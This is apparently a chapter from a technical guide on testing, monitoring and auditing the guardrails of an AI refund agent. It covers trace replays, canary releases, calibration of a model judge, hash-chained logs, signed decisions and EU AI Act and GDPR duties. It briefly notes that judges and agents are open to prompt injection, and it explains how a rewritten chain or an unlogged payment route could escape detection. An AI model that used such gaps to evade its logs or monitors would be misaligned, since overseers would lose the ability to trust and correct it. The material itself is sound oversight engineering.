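Replaying a recorded run through a guardrail has two built-in limits. A successful run may contain a forbidden call that didn't harm the final state, so refusing a call from that run isn't always a mistake. After a refusal, the live agent would have done something else, but the recording continues as if the call had gone through. The replay can therefore count refusals, but it can't measure how many tasks the agent would complete.

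The data behind a rule can also change after the call. Suppose the shop replays last month's $40 refund for the kettle, and the rule looks up order 1042 in today's database. The order already shows that refund, so the rule rejects a valid call. The trace has to include the order as it was when the agent made the request.

If the shop wants to cut its refund period from 90 days to 60, it can run both versions of the guardrail on the same traces and list only the calls where the results differ. An employee who reads that list may find that most of the newly refused refunds are for Christmas presents.

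### Observe-only mode, release thresholds and canaries

Old traces contain few examples of whatever has just changed, such as a new product or a new model, so the shop can also run the new rule on live calls in observe-only mode, the setting in AWS's gateway that records decisions without blocking. An employee can review the calls that the rule would have blocked. The existing rules should stay in force during the test, since the new one gives no protection. As with a replay, the shop doesn't learn how the agent would respond to a refusal.

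The shop should choose its release thresholds before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. For a new refund rule, they might be:

- the rule blocks every call on a list of known bad ones;
- it blocks fewer than 0.5% of legitimate refunds;
- the agent completes at least as many test tickets as before, give or take two percentage points;
- 99% of checks finish within 50 milliseconds.

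To be 95% confident that the false-block rate is below 0.5%, the shop needs about 600 legitimate refunds with no false blocks, or about 950 with one. The completion threshold is harder to check. The airline experiment had 250 runs in each condition, and its interval still extended more than eight points on either side of the estimate, so a test of that size could easily miss a two-point drop.

A canary release then applies the rule to a small share of real tickets. If the shop handles 2,000 tickets a day and chooses 5%, the rule covers 100 a day. If the rule wrongly blocks one ticket in 100, the chance of seeing no false block is about 37% on the first day and about 5% over the first three days. The shop should assign whole customers to the new rule rather than single calls, so that nobody gets both a refusal and an approval for the same request. A canary release is a weak test of how the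 rule handles attacks, because a few hundred tickets may not contain any.

To check that the guardrail still blocks attacks once it's in service, the shop can regularly send it a call that it should block. For example, a program might request a $41 refund on a $40 test order every hour and alert an employee if the request gets through. The test order should belong to a dummy account, so that no money leaves the shop if the guardrail is down. The test catches faults that leave the rule unchanged, such as an update that routes refunds around the gateway.

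### Sampling live traces

Customers complain to the shop about blocked calls but not about bad calls that the guardrail allowed, so someone has to look for those among the calls that went through.

Reading a purely random sample wastes time on harmless lookups, so the shop may prefer to read more of the risky calls and correct for this when it estimates the overall rate. Suppose 10,000 calls went through last month, including 300 large refunds. Employees read all 300 and find 6 bad ones. They also read 194 of the other 9,700 calls, or 2%, and find one. That one stands for about 50, so the estimate is 56 bad calls in 10,000, or 0.56%. Dividing the 7 bad calls by the 494 they read would give 1.4%, which is far too high. The estimate is still rough, since about 50 of the 56 come from a single call.

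### Calibrating a model judge

A language model can read every trace and score it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a service that does this continuously. It has 13 ready-made evaluators for qualities such as helpfulness and choice of tools, and users can write their own. A language model is most useful for questions that code can't answer, such as whether the customer asked for a refund. A database query is enough to find refunds above the price paid.

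Before relying on a judge, the shop has to compare its answers with those of people. Suppose employees label 200 traces and find 20 bad and 180 good. The judge flags 16 of the bad ones, so its detection rate s is 80%. It also flags 9 of the good ones, so its false-alarm rate b is 5%. If it then flags a share f of live traces, the estimated share of bad ones is

(f − b) / (s − b).

If f is 6%, this gives (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 1.3%. An uncorrected dashboard would show 6%, mostly false alarms.

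The labels limit how precise the correction can be. Nine false alarms in 180 traces are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2% to 9%. That uncertainty alone means the share of bad traces could be anything from zero to about 5%. The shop needs more labelled traces before it can use the judge to measure rare failures, although the judge can already help employees decide which traces to read first.

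Two employees should label some of the same traces without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree about whether a refund was justified, the policy is unclear, and no judge can match both of them. The judge also needs the policy in its prompt. When Ravindran and Deochake gave a model the same facts about each call but removed the explicit rules, its accuracy on their 20 scenarios fell from 100% to 75%.

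The shop has to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt, because either change can alter both error rates. Some of the labelled traces should contain hostile text, since the judge is as vulnerable to prompt injection as any other reviewing model.

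## Records and legal duties

The traces that help the shop test its guardrails also help when someone disputes a payment. Two weeks after receiving $50 for her scratched dishwasher, the buyer of order 1090 writes that the shop agreed to $500 and still owes her $450. To answer her, an employee has to find out what the agent requested, which rules applied, who approved the refund and what the payment service did.

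### The record of one refund

With invented values, a useful record of the $50 refund might hold:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | Customer 61, on ticket 340 |
| Agent | Support agent 4.2, with the versions of its model and standing instructions |
| Call | `issue_refund`, order 1090, $50 |
| Data labels | Order number from the shop's records, trusted; amount from a context that includes the ticket, untrusted |
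| Facts checked | Price paid $650, earlier refunds $0 |
| Rule version | Refund rules, version 17 |
| Verdict | `escalate` |
| Approver | Employee 7, at 14:07, with a copy of the prompt she answered |
| Outcome | Paid, with the payment service's reference number |

The versions matter because the shop keeps changing its software and rules. If it later cuts the refund period from 90 days to 60, an earlier refund on day 75 will look like an error unless the record identifies the rules in force at the time. The record also needs to include the facts that were checked, for the same reason that a trace used in a replay does.

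The employee searches for ticket 340 and finds two calls. The first is the $50 refund. The second is for $500, and its labels list one new source, a comment the customer added after the first call. In the comment, the customer claims that support agreed to $500. The rules also sent this call to employee 7, who refused it, and the outcome is "not run".

So nobody approved $500 through this system, and the figure probably came from the customer's own comment. That is a good basis for rejecting her claim, but someone at the shop could have promised her $500 by phone, and a record of tool calls wouldn't include that. The approver field also identifies only a login, not the person who used it.

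### A debugging log and evidence for an auditor

Developers keep logs mainly to fix software. A debugging log can hold the model's entire context and every error message. Developers can sample one session in ten, change the format or delete everything after a week without making the log less useful to them.

An auditor needs less detail but must be able to rely on it. The log should have an entry for every call of a stated kind, fields that an outsider can understand and a fixed retention period. The people whose actions it records shouldn't be able to change it. For example, a log that a developer can edit is weak evidence about a refund to her friend. The model's own explanation of a refund should go in the debugging log, if anywhere, because, like the PocketOS agent's confession, it isn't a record of what caused the call.

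*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, finds a similar gap between policies and evidence. Most mid-sized companies have a retention policy, but they often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An organisation chart isn't evidence of human oversight either, because an auditor would want the reviewer's name and authority to decide, the event that triggers a review, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

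### How a hash chain exposes edits

The shop already uses hashes to detect changes in tool definitions, and it can use them to link log entries too. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the new event and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the event in entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Since nobody may change an old entry, the orchestrator can't fill in one record as the call proceeds. It writes the approval and the payment as separate entries with the same call number. Three entries from ticket 340, with invented hashes cut to four characters, might be:

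| Entry | Event | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee 7 approves a $50 refund | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The payment service pays $50 | 7c1e | b20a |
| 3 | Employee 7 refuses a $500 refund | b20a | 49d3 |

Suppose someone changes the $50 in entry 1 to $500. The first hash becomes, say, 5f88, which doesn't match the 7c1e in entry 2. Removing entry 2 or swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

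But H is public, so a person who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash after the edit, which makes the new chain consistent. The new chain no longer ends in 49d3, but only someone who kept that value will notice. The shop therefore needs an outside anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash in a place that the log's administrators can't change. For example, a program could email the hash to the shop's auditor every hour.

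Without an anchor, deleting the latest entries also goes unnoticed. If an administrator removes entry 3, which records the refusal of the $500 refund, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Even with hourly anchors, someone could remove an entry without a trace before the next anchor.

An anchor can't reveal an event that never reached the log. If a script pays a refund by a route with no hook or gateway, the chain stays intact. To find such payments, the shop can compare its log with the payment service's list of refunds. The chain also can't show whether an entry is true. If the orchestrator records an approval that nobody gave, every hash will still match.

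### Signed decisions and the Open Agent Passport

A digital signature can show which system issued a decision. The decision point signs each verdict with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder issued the verdict and that nobody has altered it. SMSR's codes for memory entries are weaker evidence for an outsider because the same secret key creates and checks them, so an auditor who could check a code could also forge one.

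The Open Agent Passport, Uchibeke's scheme for limiting what an agent may do, signs every decision, including refusals. Each record contains the agent, tool, parameters, verdict and time. The published implementation links each agent's records in a SHA-256 hash chain and keeps them in write-once storage. If an operator sets the check to fail open, the log records that too.

A signed `allow` for the $50 refund is evidence that the decision point permitted it, but the money may never have gone out, so the shop needs a separate entry for the outcome. The shop also has to keep its own record of who approved the refund. The specification includes a verdict that sends a call to a person, but the implementation in Uchibeke's paper doesn't support it yet, and companies handle approvals in their own software.

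Uchibeke's service returns its decision before writing the log entry, which shortens the agent's wait by about 9 milliseconds. If the service crashes between these steps, the refund can go ahead without being logged. For payments, the shop should write the entry first and accept the delay.

Keeping one chain per agent also has a drawback, because someone can delete an agent's entire chain without breaking any other. An anchor that covers the latest hash in every agent's chain would expose the deletion.

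The scheme works only if the orchestrator requests a decision before each call and the signing key stays secret. Whoever holds the key can sign a false decision with any date on it. If the shop holds it, the signatures are weaker evidence for a customer who suspects the shop of lying than for the shop's own accountant.

### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

Whether the law requires such records depends on what the agent is for. The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies its main duties to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists specific uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that not every system in those areas counts as high-risk. The other group, under Annex I, is AI in products that EU safety law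 already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

An agent that answers customers and refunds kettles belongs to neither group. The same is true of many other business agents, including most that sort tickets, search documents or write code.

Whether an agent is high-risk can depend on its use. If the shop had an agent rank job applicants, or evaluate employees by how they handle refunds, the employment entries in Annex III would apply. If the shop sold dishwashers on credit, an agent that assessed customers' creditworthiness would probably be high-risk too, although the Act's creditworthiness entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud.

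For products, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, narrows the definition of a safety component. A system intended only for user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't perform a safety function, so a chat assistant in a lift wouldn't be high-risk just because it runs there. The Omnibus also lists agentic AI among the technology codes for organisations that assess high-risk systems, but having a code doesn't make an agent high-risk.

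The shop still has some duties under the Act. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text in a machine-readable format, and systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that use AI must support their staff's understanding of it. None of these duties requires a log of tool calls.

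### What high-risk systems must record and allow

Five articles bear most directly on tool calls:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 15 | Provider | The system has an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
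| 19 | Provider | The provider keeps the automatic logs for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | The deployer assigns competent people to oversight, monitors the system and keeps the logs for at least six months |

A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. A shop that built its own hiring agent would be both. The two retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a shop that rents a hiring agent should have a contract that gives it access to whatever the vendor stores.

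Article 12 requires logs that help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For other systems, the Act leaves the choice of data open, as aai-institute's *Record keeping* also notes. No law lists the fields in the dishwasher record, but they are a reasonable way to meet Article 12.

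*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. Such logs don't capture unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which cause many serious failures. Article 12 doesn't mention these causes, so the legal claim goes further than its wording, but the practical point is sound. Without a record of the prompt that employee 7 saw, nobody could tell whether she had a fair chance to notice a wrong amount.

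Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't require a person to approve every call. Under the article, overseers should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, they also need competence, training, authority and support. Having staff approve calls without reading them would do little to satisfy either article.

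Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its behaviour. A hostile job application that changes how an agent ranks candidates fits that description, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection. It also covers errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures.

A deployer also needs its logs to recognize risks and incidents that it must act on. Article 26 requires it to stop using a system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately.

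These duties don't apply yet. Under the Omnibus, all five articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. Guides from before July 2026 still list the old date of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. According to the Omnibus, the duties were delayed because the technical standards and the national bodies that are supposed to assess compliance were late.

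A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agents change often, so a company relying on this exemption would have to decide whether a new model or a new payment tool counts as a significant change.

### Logs that last and data that must go

A detailed log can conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under its minimisation principle, a company may process only the personal data that its purpose requires. It must not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than necessary, and people can often demand its erasure.

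The AI Act doesn't override these rules. Article 26 sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data-protection law. The shop's support agent isn't high-risk, so the shop can't use that minimum to justify keeping records and needs another reason for each one it keeps.

A company can often refuse to erase a record, because the right to erasure has exceptions for data that the company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The dishwasher's buyer therefore can't make the shop delete the refund record while she is claiming $450. But the exceptions cover only the data that the law or the claim requires. The shop may have to keep payment records for years for tax purposes, but it should usually delete the full text of a ticket, which might mention a burnt hand, much sooner.

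Deleting a ticket from inside a hash chain breaks the link to the next entry. The shop can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference and a hash in the log. A plain hash can give away short texts, however. Anyone who knows that a hash covers a four-digit order number can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. The shop should therefore add a long random number s, known as a salt:

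c = H(s ‖ text)

The log entry contains c, and the shop stores s with the text. As long as s and the text exist, an auditor can check that the text is the original. When the shop deletes them, c stays in the log and the chain remains valid, but nobody can use c to test guesses about the text.

The auditor then can't check what the ticket said or whether its data label was correct. If the shop also kept the amount, the rule version and the verdict, she can still check whether the decision followed the rules.

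Replacing names with references doesn't make a log anonymous. "Customer 61" is still personal data as long as the shop can look up who she is, and her order number may identify her even after the shop deletes her account. An erasure request also covers copies in backups, in the debugging log and in the agent's memory, where data can be difficult to delete.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance. A finished overlay for agents could specify which controls a company should apply to tool calls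 and their logs.

NIST proposed AI overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. It aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Both agent overlays were still only proposed use cases when NIST updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026. The only overlay text on that page is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI. The update mainly renamed the project, because a September executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". No vendor can yet truthfully claim to meet NIST's overlays for agents.

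A second project, on agent identity, is also at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with industry, began it in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In its call for comments, NIST (2026) asked how companies should identify and authorise agents, audit their actions and limit prompt injection. It also asked about non-repudiation, or proof of an action that the responsible party can't later deny.

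The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description that also mentions a planned demonstration project. However, the NCCoE's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", though it offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The NCCoE has yet to draft a project description.

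NIST also drew on the comments for a post about identity and authorisation practices that make agents insecure. NIST argues that most of these problems have troubled identity systems for decades and that companies should start from existing standards. This supports limiting the agent's credentials as the shop would limit any other program's. A company can do that without waiting for either project.

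### Why a mapping isn't proof of compliance

Vendors often publish a table that matches each entry on a risk list with a feature of their product. Microsoft maps its toolkit to all ten OWASP risks for agents and claims full coverage of seven of the ten risks on OWASP's list for MCP. One of the seven is a lack of audit records, which the toolkit addresses with a hash-chained log of attempted calls, decisions and outcomes. But the toolkit's April version checks each call separately, so a shop that relied on the table could still issue two $400 refunds for a $450 coffee machine, because each refund is below the purchase price.

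Uchibeke claims full or partial coverage of eight of the ten agentic risks, but only one of the eight is fully covered. Only four of the ten risk names in the paper's table correspond to those in OWASP's published list. The others include "Excessive Agency" and "Logging & Monitoring".

The OWASP list describes risks and sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. A mapping to a standard that does set requirements still leaves most of the work to the company. For example, Uchibeke maps the audit controls in SP 800-53 to the passport's signed log entries, but those controls also cover how long a company keeps its records, which a signature does not determine.

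A toolkit that can enforce a price limit doesn't do so until somebody writes the rule. Some legal duties also fall on people, whatever software the shop has bought. If it deployed a hiring agent, Article 26 would require it to find and train an employee with the authority to oversee the agent.

A mapping can still help a buyer decide what to test. For the row on audit records, the shop could ask the vendor to retrieve the dishwasher refund from a test log and verify it against an outside anchor. The shop could then delete the last entry and ask the vendor to run the check again.
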